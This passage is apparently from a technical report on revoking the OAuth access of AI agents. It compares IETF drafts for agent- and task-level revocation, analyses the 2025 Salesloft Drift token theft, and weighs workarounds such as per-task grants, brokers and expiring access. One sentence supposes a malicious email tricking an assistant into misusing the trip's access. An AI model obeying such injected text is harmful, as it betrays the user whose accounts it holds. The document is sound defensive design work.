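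One agent can also have several identifiers. An operator may register its phone app, website and desktop program as separate clients, and a service that disables only one leaves the others connected. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that servers let such clients share a grant, so that a single DELETE request would end access on every platform, but elsewhere they list the same idea as out of scope.

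The simplest fix is to register every agent as its own client. If that is impractical, an operator could request a separate grant for each of Dana's agents under one client identifier, each with its own `grant_id`. Australian open banking requires banks to support such concurrent grants between the same customer, app and bank, and Grant Management was designed with this in mind. The operator would have to keep the tokens separate, because an agent using another's token would still have access after its own grant was revoked. Tasks that share a grant raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

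### A draft request that names an agent

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a revocation request that identifies an agent instead of a token or a grant. It is an individual IETF draft by two employees of the telecommunications company China Mobile. Version 00 is dated 27 April 2026 and expires on 29 October.

The caller sends a POST request to `/agent/revoke` on an authorization server. The JSON body must contain three fields:

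- `agent_id` identifies the agent.
- `reason` contains a code, such as `SECURITY_INCIDENT`, and a description.
- `cascade_depth` sets how far the revocation spreads to other agents that this one has authorized. A value of 0 limits it to the named agent, and -1 removes the limit.

Chen and Su also recommend a `context` field for the audit record, containing the identity of the person who ordered the revocation, their network address and a request number. Other optional fields let the caller suspend the agent for a number of seconds (`revoke_for_duration`) or list permissions to remove or keep (`revoke_scopes` and `retain_scopes`), instead of cutting off its access permanently.

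The server's response contains much more than the success code of RFC 7009. In the example, the server has revoked the named agent, three agents below it and 15 tokens, with no failures. The response also lists each agent and gives a reference to an audit log. That would help an incident responder, although the figures cover only the authorization server's own records.

The request has no field for a user, which is its biggest gap for Dana. If `agent_id` refers to the assistant as a product, her request would disconnect everyone who uses it. If it refers to her own copy, the server needs a different identifier for each user's copy, and Chen and Su don't explain how agents would get one. They also don't explain how the server knows which tokens belong to which agent. The new endpoint wouldn't help a server that has issued tokens to two agents under one client identifier.

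Other parts are unfinished. The security considerations section contains only "TBD", with no guidance on who should be allowed to call an endpoint that could shut down a whole tree of agents. The example returns a 400 error for an unknown agent, but the list of status codes gives 404 for that case. `revoke_all_tokens` defaults to true, and it is unclear what happens if a caller keeps the default but asks to remove only one permission. The draft also doesn't specify whether old tokens work again after a suspension. It is a helpful list of what an agent revocation request might include, but developers couldn't yet rely on it to build compatible servers.

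### The Drift compromise: one client at hundreds of companies

In August 2025, several companies had to cut off one client, Drift, for all its users. Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales and marketing. Companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

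The attacker used the chatbot's tokens to copy data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google). Shutting down the chatbot alone would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker, not the chatbot, was presenting the tokens.

Google said it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). TechTarget's *News brief* later reported that more than 700 were affected, omitting "potentially". Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) described possible access to "a small number" of customers' data. Fewer than 700 companies may therefore have lost data, but a single integration gave access to all of them.

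Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its own case. The attacker logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, explored it over several days, and on 17 August exported the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The revocations began three days later:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
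| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Larsen and colleagues |
| 25 August | Cloudflare | Disabled its Drift user account and revoked the client ID and secrets | Cloudflare |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | Disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce for all customers | Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Revoked Drift Email's tokens and disabled Drift's integration with Google Workspace | Larsen and colleagues |
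| 28 August, announced 19:16 UTC | Salesforce | Disabled all other Salesloft integrations | Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline, having already replaced its central client keys | Salesloft |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restored the Salesloft integrations, except Drift | Salesforce |

(Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives 27 August as the date on which it disabled Drift. At 04:09 UTC on the 28th it was still the evening of the 27th in California.)

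The revocation on 20 August covered only Drift's Salesforce tokens and came after the last known theft from Salesforce, so it could only prevent further theft. Google revoked Drift Email's tokens eight days later, on 28 August, when it confirmed that the attacker had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Revoking a client's access at one authorization server doesn't alert the others, and each company acted when it learned of its own exposure.

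Drift could also still get new tokens after the old ones were revoked. In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to disconnect Drift from Salesforce and authorize it again. Investigators later found that the attacker had taken tokens from Drift's own systems, and the security firm Mandiant dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. None of these accounts reports that the attacker stole the replacement tokens, but customers who followed the advice gave new tokens to an application from which an intruder had recently stolen the old ones. Salesforce removed that risk on its side on 28 August by disabling the client.

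Salesloft replaced the client keys, which was the broadest measure against the stolen OAuth tokens, and reported that it had invalidated all affected tokens. Changing a client's keys doesn't necessarily invalidate its tokens in every service. A confidential client must authenticate to use a refresh token, so a thief who has only the old key can't renew access, but an API may accept an existing access token until it expires. The change didn't affect connections that used API keys, which customers had to revoke themselves in each outside service.

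Salesforce's second step on 28 August shows how revoking too many connections can disrupt customers' work. It disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as well as Drift, although Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity on the main platform. For ten days, customers couldn't synchronize records between Salesforce and Salesloft, and Salesloft's deal and forecasting pages were unavailable. Salesforce called the step precautionary, which was defensible while nobody knew how far the intruder had got. Mandiant later confirmed that Drift and the main platform ran in separate environments.

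Administrators also had to work out which calls were the attacker's. The stolen tokens were genuine, so a log entry naming Drift as the client could have recorded a call by either Drift or the attacker. Salesloft published the network addresses Drift normally connected from and advised partners to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. This method infers the caller from the address, so it would fail against an intruder who made calls from inside Drift's own systems.

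### Tokens that strangers find

The attacker was looking for further credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all, which it could do because it had issued them. A person who finds another company's token usually can't revoke it, since RFC 7009 requires the credentials of the client it was issued to.

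Anyone who finds a GitHub token, in a public repository or elsewhere, can submit it to a GitHub API without logging in, and GitHub revokes it. In March 2026, GitHub extended the API from personal access tokens to OAuth app tokens and to the user tokens and refresh tokens of GitHub Apps, the kinds a connected agent is likely to hold (GitHub, 2026). One request can contain up to 1,000 tokens, and a caller can make 60 requests an hour, so a responder could submit up to 60,000 tokens an hour.

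The danger of letting strangers revoke tokens is limited, because a caller must have the token and could already use it to do worse. Revocation can still harm an owner whose automation suddenly stops, because GitHub can't reactivate a revoked token. GitHub records the event in the owner's security log and emails the owner, so the owner can tell why the automation stopped.

The API is of little use to Dana if she merely distrusts her coding agent, because she has never seen its token. It helps when someone finds a leaked token and doesn't know whose agent it belongs to. The finder should submit every token in the leak, because GitHub lists access tokens and refresh tokens as separate types in its announcement and doesn't promise that revoking one revokes the other. The API doesn't accept GitHub App installation tokens.

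## Why one task is harder to revoke than one grant

Dana's trip is cancelled, and she wants the assistant to stop working on it but keep compiling the weekly digest. She still trusts the assistant, so she can tell it to drop the trip, which is often enough. But if a leftover step runs anyway, the mail, calendar and expenses services will accept its calls. To block those calls, she has to revoke grants, some of which the digest also needs.

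The assistant's two tasks use its three grants as follows:

| Grant | Trip | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Expenses | Yes | No |

Revoking all three grants would also stop the digest, but if Dana revokes only the expenses grant, the assistant can still write to hotels and add flights to her calendar.

### Over-revocation and under-revocation

A task can use several grants, and a grant can serve several tasks. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), an August preprint about withdrawing authority within networks of agents, measures the two errors that can result. Over-revocation is the number of agents that lose authority they should have kept, and under-revocation is the number that keep authority they should have lost.

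The same definitions work for tasks if we count each task's use of a grant. The table has five of these uses, and Dana wants to end the three that belong to the trip. Let *S* be the set of uses she wants to end and *M* the set her revocations end. Over-revocation is then the number of uses in *M* but not in *S*, or |*M* \ *S*|, and under-revocation is the number in *S* but not in *M*, or |*S* \ *M*|.

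| Grants Dana revokes | Over-revocation | Under-revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, calendar and expenses | 2 | 0 |
| Expenses only | 0 | 2 |
| Expenses and mail | 1 | 1 |
| Expenses and calendar | 1 | 1 |

The errors always add up to two, because each of the two shared grants causes one error whether she revokes it or keeps it. She could avoid both kinds of error only if no other task used any of the trip's grants. Over-revocation gets worse as more tasks share a grant. If ten other tasks used the mail grant, revoking it would disrupt all ten.

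Liu and colleagues treat over-revocation as a failure of availability and correctness, and under-revocation as a failure of security. Which failure Dana should risk depends on why she is ending the trip. If her plans changed, she can probably tolerate some leftover access. If a malicious email has tricked the assistant into misusing the trip's access, losing a digest matters less than stopping the misuse.

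Narrower permissions reduce the overlap between tasks. The digest task only needs to read mail, while the trip task also needs to send it, so removing the sending permission would stop the assistant from writing to hotels without affecting the digest. But both tasks need to read mail, so removing the shared reading permission from the trip task would also remove it from the digest.

In ordinary products, revoking one connection can already disable another. *External auth granular revoking*, a post on Atlassian's developer forum, describes an app with separate connections to Google Drive and Google Sheets. When a user removed the Drive connection on Atlassian's side, Google withdrew all the app's permissions. Atlassian still listed the Sheets connection, but every request through it failed.

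### The picnic example

The individual IETF draft *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a picnic to illustrate the problem. It describes requirements and proposes no protocol. Revision 03, dated 25 August 2026, expires in February 2027.

On Monday, a user called Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather forecast and searches for parks. On Tuesday afternoon, after choosing a park, it asks for two more permissions, one to book the spot and one to add the event to her calendar. Chen and colleagues want Alice to be able to say "Cancel the picnic planning" and instantly revoke everything connected with it, without affecting the assistant's other tasks. Their July revision applied this requirement only to permissions. By August they had added pending actions, which would include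 a booking the assistant has prepared but not yet made.

OAuth has no standard request that revokes everything related to one task, such as `picnic-task-123`. Chen and colleagues point out that the application would therefore have to keep its own record of which tokens belong to that task.

### Grants lose the reason for access

On Tuesday, Alice sees a consent screen for giving the assistant access to a booking service. The screen doesn't mention the picnic, because OAuth has no standard way for the assistant to send that context to the authorization server. Chen and colleagues mainly worry that Alice might approve the request blindly or mistake it for a scam. The missing context also makes revocation harder, because the server can't find permissions by reason if it never received the reasons.

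Merging grants makes a single task even harder to revoke. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020), an OAuth working group draft that expired in November 2020, proposed that apps ask for permissions as they need them and combine them in a single grant. The aim was to spare developers from tracking a separate grant for each group of permissions, but a user would need those separate grants to end one task. Alice's calendar grant would contain permission to read and write, with nothing to show that she approved writing for the picnic.

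A later task may not appear in the server's records. Suppose that in May Dana approved access to her mail for the trip, and in June she set up the digest. The assistant already had a token that could read mail, so it didn't need to ask for another approval. The mail server therefore can't warn her that revoking the grant will stop the digest.

Restrictions can also be lost between the user's approval and the credential. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The agent's software records both limits correctly but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver a message the user never approved.

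More detailed permissions would help when the details are known in advance. Rich Authorization Requests, an existing OAuth extension, lets a client request permission to pay a stated amount to a stated recipient. But on Monday Alice's assistant hasn't yet chosen a park, so it can't state the recipient or the amount. *Beyond OAuth*, a March 2026 preprint, gives the example of paying "a quarter of my Citi balance", an amount nobody can write into a permission before checking the balance.

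### Tokens have no shared task identifier

If every token for the trip carried the same identifier, each server could find its own part of the task. Chen and colleagues describe a similar need in an insurance company, where four agents in turn receive, verify, assess and pay a claim. The claim number should accompany the work throughout, but OAuth tokens have no standard field for it. Developers add their own fields, which other companies' servers may not support. Transaction tokens, another IETF draft, can carry this information between services, but only within one trust domain, and Dana's mail, calendar and expenses systems belong to different companies.

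A standard field would not be enough either. The assistant uses the same mail token for the trip and the digest, so one label on that token can't distinguish them. The assistant would have to request a separate token for each task and use the right one on every call. Mission-Bound Authorization, a proposal by McGuinness, would instead give the authorization server a lasting record of each task, and someone could revoke that record independently of the tokens.

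### New access during revocation

Even an operator with a complete list of the trip's tokens can miss one if the assistant is still running. Many authorization servers replace a refresh token each time a client uses it, which allows the following sequence:

1. At 10:00:00, the operator lists the trip's tokens.
2. At 10:00:01, the assistant renews its access to expenses, and the server issues a new access token and a new refresh token.
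3. At 10:00:02, the operator submits the old refresh token for revocation. The server returns 200 even though that token was already invalid, and the new tokens may keep working.

A task can also gain permissions that nobody had listed. If Alice cancels the picnic on Tuesday while the consent screen is still open on her phone, and then approves the request out of habit, the assistant gains permission to book a park for the cancelled picnic.

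The remedy is to stop issuing new access before revoking the old. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a September preprint, proposes a protocol that does this. Each original authorization has a version number. Revoking the authorization retires that version, so the issuer refuses any further request made under it. Each service then sets up a "fence", a point after which it rejects actions that depend on the retired version. In a small test suite with no real outside services, an action that the agent had already scheduled still went through when the version was retired without fences, but the same kind of action failed with them.

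Blocking new access is much easier for a whole user than for a single task. Under Global Token Revocation, the server issues no new tokens until Dana logs in again. To end only the trip task, the mail server would have to stop renewing that task's access and keep renewing the digest's, but the two renewal requests look the same. The assistant's own software, or a broker with a record of both tasks, therefore has to block the trip task's access.

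### Each server acts alone

The operator has to send a separate request to each of the trip's three authorization servers, and some may fail. If a larger task depends on five servers, and each completes a revocation 99% of the time, independently of the others, then all five succeed about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). About one cancellation in twenty therefore leaves some access in place.

The result changes little if the failures are not independent. If they never coincided, the chance of complete success would be exactly 95%. If all five servers always failed together, the chance would be 99%, but each failure would leave the whole task's access intact.

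Retrying helps with brief faults. If a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the first, all five servers complete the revocation in about 99.95% of cases. Retries don't help if a server has no revocation endpoint, and if a server is down all afternoon, they won't succeed until it recovers.

A task is fully revoked only when every server has stopped accepting its tokens. If the mail and calendar services reject the trip's tokens within a second, but the expenses API accepts its token for another 59 minutes, the trip's revocation window is 59 minutes. Using more servers also makes a delay more likely. If each of five servers has a 1% chance of taking more than a minute, there is about a 5% chance that revoking the task will take more than a minute. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker can use the remaining tokens while an administrator revokes them one by one.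 Sending all the requests at once removes the wait between requests, but the administrator still has to wait for the slowest server.

A database can group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. OAuth offers nothing similar across servers, and Chen and colleagues noted in their July revision that there is no standard way to end the authority of a group of agents as a unit. All-or-nothing would be the wrong rule for a cancellation anyway. If the expenses server fails to respond, restoring the trip's access to mail would only leave more access to revoke. The operator should keep the revocations that succeeded and retry the others.

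Partial revocation can still leave a task half finished. If the assistant loses access to mail before it has cancelled the hotel, Dana may have to pay for the room. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted.

The operator also needs a way to describe an incomplete result. Zhu and Wang distinguish between proof that the authority has ended, proof that some of it remains, and "indeterminate", which covers missing or conflicting evidence. Their protocol never treats a timeout as success. By that rule, if two servers have confirmed the revocation and the third hasn't replied, the assistant shouldn't tell Dana that the trip's access is gone.

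### Workaround: a separate grant for each task

If the trip and the digest each had their own grants, Dana could revoke the trip's three and leave the digest's two. But she would have to approve five requests instead of three, and every new task would add more. Requests also multiply when several agents share a task. Chen and colleagues count up to one consent prompt for each agent. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

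The assistant must also keep each grant's tokens apart, as with agents that share a client identifier. Denniss described separate grants for an app's contacts and calendar features as a possible alternative to his own proposal, but said they would be more burdensome for developers.

Some providers make this approach impractical. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client identifier, and when a client exceeds the limit, Google invalidates the oldest token without warning. If the assistant started ten tasks a week, each with its own Google token, and never removed old tokens, it would reach the limit in about ten weeks. The next task might then disconnect the digest, which runs indefinitely and is therefore likely to have the oldest token.

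Removing old tokens could disconnect the agent even sooner. In a Google forum thread, *Multiple OAuth clients in the same Google Cloud project revoking each other's*, a developer reports that revoking one client's token also invalidated another client's token for the same user. A reply explains that the tokens depend on the user's grant to the whole project, not to each client. The developer's only fix was to split the project in two. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits the failure the developer on Atlassian's forum described. An operator should test whether a provider keeps grants separate before relying on that separation.

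### Workaround: a broker that tracks tasks

A broker could hold Dana's three grants and record which task each request belongs to. She would approve each service once. If she cancelled the trip, the broker would refuse requests for the trip and continue to accept requests for the digest.

This works better if the agent never receives the tokens. If the broker gives the assistant a mail token, the assistant can use it for either task until it expires. A broker that acts as a gateway, keeping the tokens and forwarding each call itself, can refuse the next call for the trip. But then every task stops whenever the broker is down, and an intruder who gets into the broker can reach all the connections, as happened with Drift.

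The broker must also be able to trust the task labels. If the assistant labels its own calls, a mistake or an attack could label a trip call as part of the digest. It is safer for the broker to give each task its own session when Dana starts the task and to take the label from that session. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a research system that already does part of this. It keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and invalidates session tokens when the user revokes the authorization behind them.

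Revoking one task also requires a record of tasks and tokens, which Chen and colleagues call "complex" and "non-standard", and it is easy to make errors in it. Suppose the broker ends a grant once no task needs it, and Dana cancels the trip and the digest at the same moment. One process handles the trip and keeps the mail grant because the digest still appears to use mail. Another handles the digest and keeps the grant because the trip still appears to use it. The mail grant therefore remains after both tasks are gone. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an agent with two sources of authority. The remedy in both cases is to evaluate simultaneous cancellations together.

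### Workaround: access that expires with the task

Access with an end date expires even if no one remembers to revoke it. The trip's access could end on the day Dana was due to return. The many-to-many problem remains, though, because an end date on the mail grant the trip shares with the digest would stop the digest too. The trip would need either its own grants, along with the extra consent prompts they require, or a broker that applies a separate deadline to each task.

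The deadline is also a guess, because the authorization server can't detect when a task finishes. Chen and colleagues describe the same gap on a personal computer, where the operating system can't link a permission to the lifetime of a task that runs in the cloud. If Dana cancels on Tuesday and the access expires on Friday, the assistant keeps it for three more days unless someone revokes it. A shorter deadline may interrupt useful work. Google lets administrators of its cloud platform require users to log in again after 1 to 24 hours, but warns that a long-running server job using a person's credentials will fail at that point because nobody is there to log in.

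South suggests limiting the number of operations instead, so that the possible harm stays predictable even if revocation is late. At the assistant's pace of two calls a second, a limit of 1,200 calls would allow at most ten minutes of activity. If a trip needed more calls, the assistant would have to stop until Dana approved another batch. The limit also has to cover the whole task. If the mail, calendar and expenses services each counted to 1,200 separately, the assistant could make 3,600 calls, so the services would need a shared counter or a gateway that counts for all three.

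## Proposed standards that make a task revocable

Dana can't revoke only the trip because no authorization server has a record of it. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) would have the server store a record, called a Mission, of a task that a person has approved. Each Mission has its own identifier, permissions and expiry date. Revoking a Mission stops the server from issuing new tokens for that task and doesn't affect other tasks. The proposal is an individual IETF draft, version 00, dated 6 July 2026.

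### From a task to a token

Suppose for now that Dana's employer runs one authorization server for mail, calendar and expenses. When she asks the assistant to book a trip to Lisbon, the assistant gets its access in six steps:

1. The assistant describes the task in a Mission Intent and submits it through a Pushed Authorization Request. This existing OAuth extension lets a client send the details of a request straight to the server, so they don't pass through the browser, where someone could alter them.
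2. The server derives the permissions the task needs, which the draft calls the Authority Set. Each entry contains a service, the permitted actions and any limits on them.
3. Dana logs in, reads the permissions and approves them.
4. The server stores the Mission as `active` and links it to the authorization code and refresh token it issues.
5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. Every access token for the trip contains the permissions it carries and a `mission` claim, which holds the Mission's identifier, its issuer and a hash of the approved permissions.
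6. Each time the assistant requests or refreshes a token, the server first checks that the Mission is still active.

The Mission Intent for the trip might look like this:

```json
{
  "goal": "Book a trip to Lisbon, 9 to 12 November",
  "resources": ["https://mail.example.com",
                "https://calendar.example.com",
                "https://expenses.example.com"],
  "constraints": ["Keep each expense claim under 1,500 euros"],
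  "expires_at": "2026-11-30T23:59:59Z",
  "controls": { "max_derivations": 200 }
}
```

The goal, the resources and the expiry date are mandatory. None of this text grants permission by itself, but the server might use the constraint to derive permission to file claims with a `max_amount` of 1,500 euros. That limit applies to each action, so the assistant could still file three claims of 1,400 euros.

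`max_derivations` limits how many times the server may issue tokens for the task. If the assistant uses a separate five-minute token for each of the three services, it needs 36 tokens an hour, so a limit of 200 would last about five and a half hours of continuous work.

McGuinness's draft doesn't standardize how a server turns a task into permissions, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same Intent. If the client proposes exact permissions, the server may only narrow them and must get the same result each time under the same policy. A server may also use a language model to help derive permissions from free text, but then the result may vary. Because the derived permissions can differ, the draft requires the approval screen to show them to Dana, not just "Book a trip to Lisbon".

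### The two hashes

At approval, the server computes two hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the underlying data. `intent_hash` covers the Mission Intent and `authority_hash` covers the Authority Set. The server computes both in the same way:

```
hash = "sha-256:" + base64url( SHA-256( JCS( {iss, typ, value} ) ) )
```

Here `value` is the Intent or the Authority Set, `typ` indicates which of the two it is, and `iss` is the server's address. JCS is a standard way of writing JSON so that the same data always produces the same bytes. Including `iss` prevents someone from presenting one server's approved permissions as another's.

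An auditor can use the hashes to check whether anyone has changed the stored task or permissions since Dana approved them. The hashes don't prove that she understood the screen, or that it showed her the permissions accurately. A service that receives a token with only some of the trip's permissions can't recompute `authority_hash` from them, because the hash covers the whole set.

The hash can't serve as the task handle either. If Dana approved two trips with identical permissions, both Missions would have the same `authority_hash`. To cancel one of them, she would need that Mission's identifier, a random string that the server never reuses.

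### What happens when Dana cancels the trip

The server must give Dana, administrators and whoever approved the Mission (if not Dana) an authenticated way to revoke it by its identifier. Unlike RFC 7009 and Grant Management, this requires neither a token nor the assistant's cooperation. McGuinness leaves the form of the request to each deployment, so Dana might press a button on an account page while an administrator uses a console.

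Dana cancels at 10:00:00, and the Mission's state changes permanently from `active` to `revoked`. At 10:00:01 the assistant tries to renew its access to expenses. The server returns the error `invalid_grant` and issues no token. Nobody has to list the trip's tokens before cancelling, because the server checks the Mission at every renewal. The server must check the Mission and issue the token as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, Dana could cancel just after the check and the server would still issue a token.

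Access tokens that the assistant already has keep working until they expire. McGuinness uses a five-minute lifetime in his examples, which would allow up to 600 more calls at the assistant's pace. Short lifetimes are only a recommendation, but no token from this server may outlast the Mission's expiry date.

A resource server can cut this short if it uses introspection to ask the issuer about each token. Under the draft, support for this is optional on both sides. The issuer reports a token as active only if both the token and its Mission are valid:

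| Token | Mission | Resource server checks signature and expiry only | Resource server asks the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Active | Accepts the call | `active: true`, Mission state `active` |
| Valid | Revoked | Accepts the call | `active: false`, Mission state `revoked` |
| Expired | Active or revoked | Rejects the call | `active: false`, no Mission state |

The digest continues because it has its own Mission and refresh token. A hotel booking the assistant made before 10:00 also stands, because revoking a Mission doesn't undo completed actions.

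### How a Mission differs from a grant and from Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) let a client ask for detailed permissions but don't record the task those permissions are for, so the task has no state to set to "revoked". Missions use the RFC 9396 format for the Authority Set and also record the task and its state.

The difference from a grant is smaller. McGuinness argues that a grant under the OpenID Foundation's Grant Management draft has no task, no hashes and no check before the server issues further tokens. But deleting such a grant also ends its refresh tokens, so on a single server Dana could get much of the same result by using a separate grant for each task.

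A Mission has three advantages over that workaround. The server has a record of what the access is for, so it can show Dana an entry called "Book a trip to Lisbon" rather than a list of permissions. Dana can end the Mission herself. And its permissions can't grow after approval, whereas a client can merge new permissions into an existing grant. If the trip needs more access, Dana has to approve a new Mission or a successor to the old one.

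### What one server can solve

Missions remove most of the obstacles to revoking a task when one authorization server covers all the services involved. Across several servers, some of them remain:

| Obstacle | One authorization server | Several authorization servers |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks share a grant | Each task has its own Mission and tokens | Same, on every server that supports Missions |
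| No record of why the agent has access | The server stores the goal | Each server needs its own Mission or a reference to a shared one |
| No common task identifier | Every token carries it | Requires the cross-domain companion draft |
| The agent renews access during revocation | The server refuses | The issuer can refuse only requests that reach it |
| Some servers revoke and others fail | Does not arise | Remains |

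Missions also help when a user approves a task before its details are known. A server could limit Chen and colleagues' picnic planner to bookings under a certain price instead of listing every park. But the Intent must still contain the booking service's address, so if the planner later finds a better service, Alice has to approve again.

Even with one server, revoking the Mission might not stop the assistant from working on the trip. The assistant may still have an ordinary mail grant from before Missions existed, which the revocation doesn't end. The mail API can prevent this by rejecting any token without a `mission` claim, but the employer would first have to move every other mail client to Missions.

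The assistant could also use the digest's token to read mail for the trip, so its software or a gateway still has to keep the two tasks' tokens apart. McGuinness leaves checking individual actions to a separate runtime layer and recommends that layer for agents that take consequential actions on their own.

### Dana's trip across three authorization servers

In Dana's actual set-up, the trip depends on three authorization servers that belong to different companies. If all three supported only the main draft, she would approve three Missions with unrelated identifiers and have to revoke each one separately.

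A companion draft, *Mission Cross-Domain Projection*, lets an authorization server in another company honor a Mission it didn't create. Dana's employer could issue a single Mission for the trip, and the expenses system's server would accept it and issue its own tokens with the same `mission` claim. If Dana revoked the Mission, her employer's server would refuse to vouch for the assistant again, but it would have no view of the tokens the expenses server had already issued. How soon those tokens stop working depends on the companion draft and on the expenses server.

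Introspection doesn't fully solve this, because only a Mission's issuer may report its state. If the expenses API queries its own authorization server about a token, the response can identify the Mission but can't include whether Dana has revoked it. Two more companion drafts address this. *Mission Status* lets authorized parties look up a Mission by its identifier, and adds standard operations to suspend, resume or complete one. *Mission Lifecycle Signals* sends state changes to other servers through the Shared Signals Framework.

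The servers must also trust one another. According to the blog post *Client Context and ID-JAG for Mission-Bound OAuth*, most enterprise services already trust the customer's identity provider, so companies can rely on it instead of setting up trust separately for each pair. The cross-domain companion therefore builds on ID-JAG, which lets an application get a token for another company's API through an identity provider that both sides already trust (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*).

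That could cover the expenses system, which relies on Dana's employer to log her in. It wouldn't cover a personal calendar with no link to her employer, so Dana would need a second Mission there and would have to remember to revoke it too. The companion draft also handles only one step between companies, so if the expenses system passed part of the work to a third company, the Mission wouldn't extend to that company.

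McGuinness cites these companion drafts only by year but gives revision numbers for other drafts, including some of his own, so he had probably not submitted the companions to the IETF by July. The related blog post *Why a Mission Authority Server* proposes moving Missions to a dedicated server whose records the ordinary authorization servers would use. The proposed endpoint names and message formats are still provisional.

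### AAuth Mission: a decision on every token request

Hardt, who specified OAuth 2.0, is designing AAuth, a separate protocol for agents. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) describes an optional layer in which an agent's own authorization server acts as its Mission Authority and takes part in every later authorization. The idea comes from a military doctrine in which commanders set an objective and its limits and let units decide how to achieve it.

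The agent proposes a task in ordinary prose, because it may not know which services it will need. The Mission Authority can ask questions, refer the proposal to a person or add context before it returns an approved text. For each token it needs, the agent sends the Mission Authority a hash of that text. The Mission Authority then decides whether the request fits the task, and may use rules, an AI model or a person to do so.

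Suppose the assistant needs a token from the expenses system, which has its own authorization server. The Mission Authority forwards the request, and the expenses server returns a token with an assessment of the risk. The Mission Authority compares both with the approved task before it adds its own signature, and the expenses API checks the two signatures. Once Dana revokes the trip, the Mission Authority can refuse to sign, so the assistant can't get a usable new token from any of the three servers. This works better than three separate Missions, as long as all three servers support AAuth.

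AAuth also suits the picnic planner, which could ask for access to a newly found booking service without a new Mission. However, the planner's access is less predictable than under the OAuth proposal, where Alice approves a fixed list of permissions. Under AAuth, she approves a description that the Mission Authority interprets again for each request.

Hardt's proposal does not make it easier to stop tokens already issued. When someone suspends a mission, those tokens remain valid until they expire, and Hardt describes no way to recall them after a revocation. Services can't see the mission's state and check only the tokens' signatures.

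Another weakness is that the identifier is the hash of the approved text, so two tasks with identical text would share one. If Dana requested the same digest twice, an order to revoke one wouldn't show which was meant. Hardt recommends adding something unique to the text, such as a timestamp, but doesn't require it.

The interface for suspending and revoking missions is only a sketch, and the error codes are undecided. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a June draft of the underlying protocol, is more recent and treats agent governance as a separate layer that works with any of the protocol's four ways of getting access.

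### The Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol

In March, *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, 2026) proposed a protocol with its own token format, method of identifying agents and revocation model. The much narrower August revision, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), defines no new endpoints or token claims and instead makes existing OAuth protections mandatory.

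The August version is more useful for revoking one agent than for revoking one task. Each running instance of an agent uses its own client registration and must prove it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key. But each authorization covers only one service, so Dana's trip would need three authorizations, with nothing to link them.

Agents can pass narrower access on to other agents. Kumar recommends, but doesn't require, that servers be able to revoke every token derived from the original authorization, and lets them choose the method. Resource servers have to check for revocation only if the deployment's risk assessment calls for it. A resource server could therefore comply with the profile and still accept a revoked token until it expires.

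### Objections

Giving each task its own grant means more consent prompts, and Missions don't remove that burden. If Dana starts ten tasks a week, she has to approve at least ten Missions. Even the digest would eventually need a new Mission, because every Mission must have an expiry date. McGuinness replies that one approval covers all the tokens for a task, and that short jobs with a single request should keep using ordinary OAuth. He still recommends a separate Mission for each task, because a broad permanent one would bring back the problem of shared access.

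Hardt allows the Mission Authority to approve a proposal without asking a person, which can reduce the number of prompts. Kumar rules this out for access on a person's behalf, where an automated policy may refuse or narrow a request but may not replace the person's approval. Automatic approval seems reasonable for a task that only reads mail to write a digest, but much less so for one that spends money on a trip.

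A second worry is privacy, because every token for the trip carries the same identifier. The mail, calendar and expenses companies could combine their logs and reconstruct what Dana was doing. McGuinness accepts this because auditors also need to link those records. He suggests giving each service a token with only its own permissions, and leaves separate identifiers for each service to future work. Separate identifiers would make it harder for the services to compare records, but the issuer would still know about the whole task.

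It would be hard to let Dana cancel the task in one place without the issuer seeing some of the assistant's activity, but how much it sees can vary. In the basic OAuth design, the issuer sees requests for tokens but not the calls the assistant makes with them. If the services also check the token with the issuer on every call, revocation is faster, but the issuer gets a record of when the assistant uses each service. In AAuth, the Mission Authority sees every authorization decision, which Hardt acknowledges makes it a valuable target for attackers.

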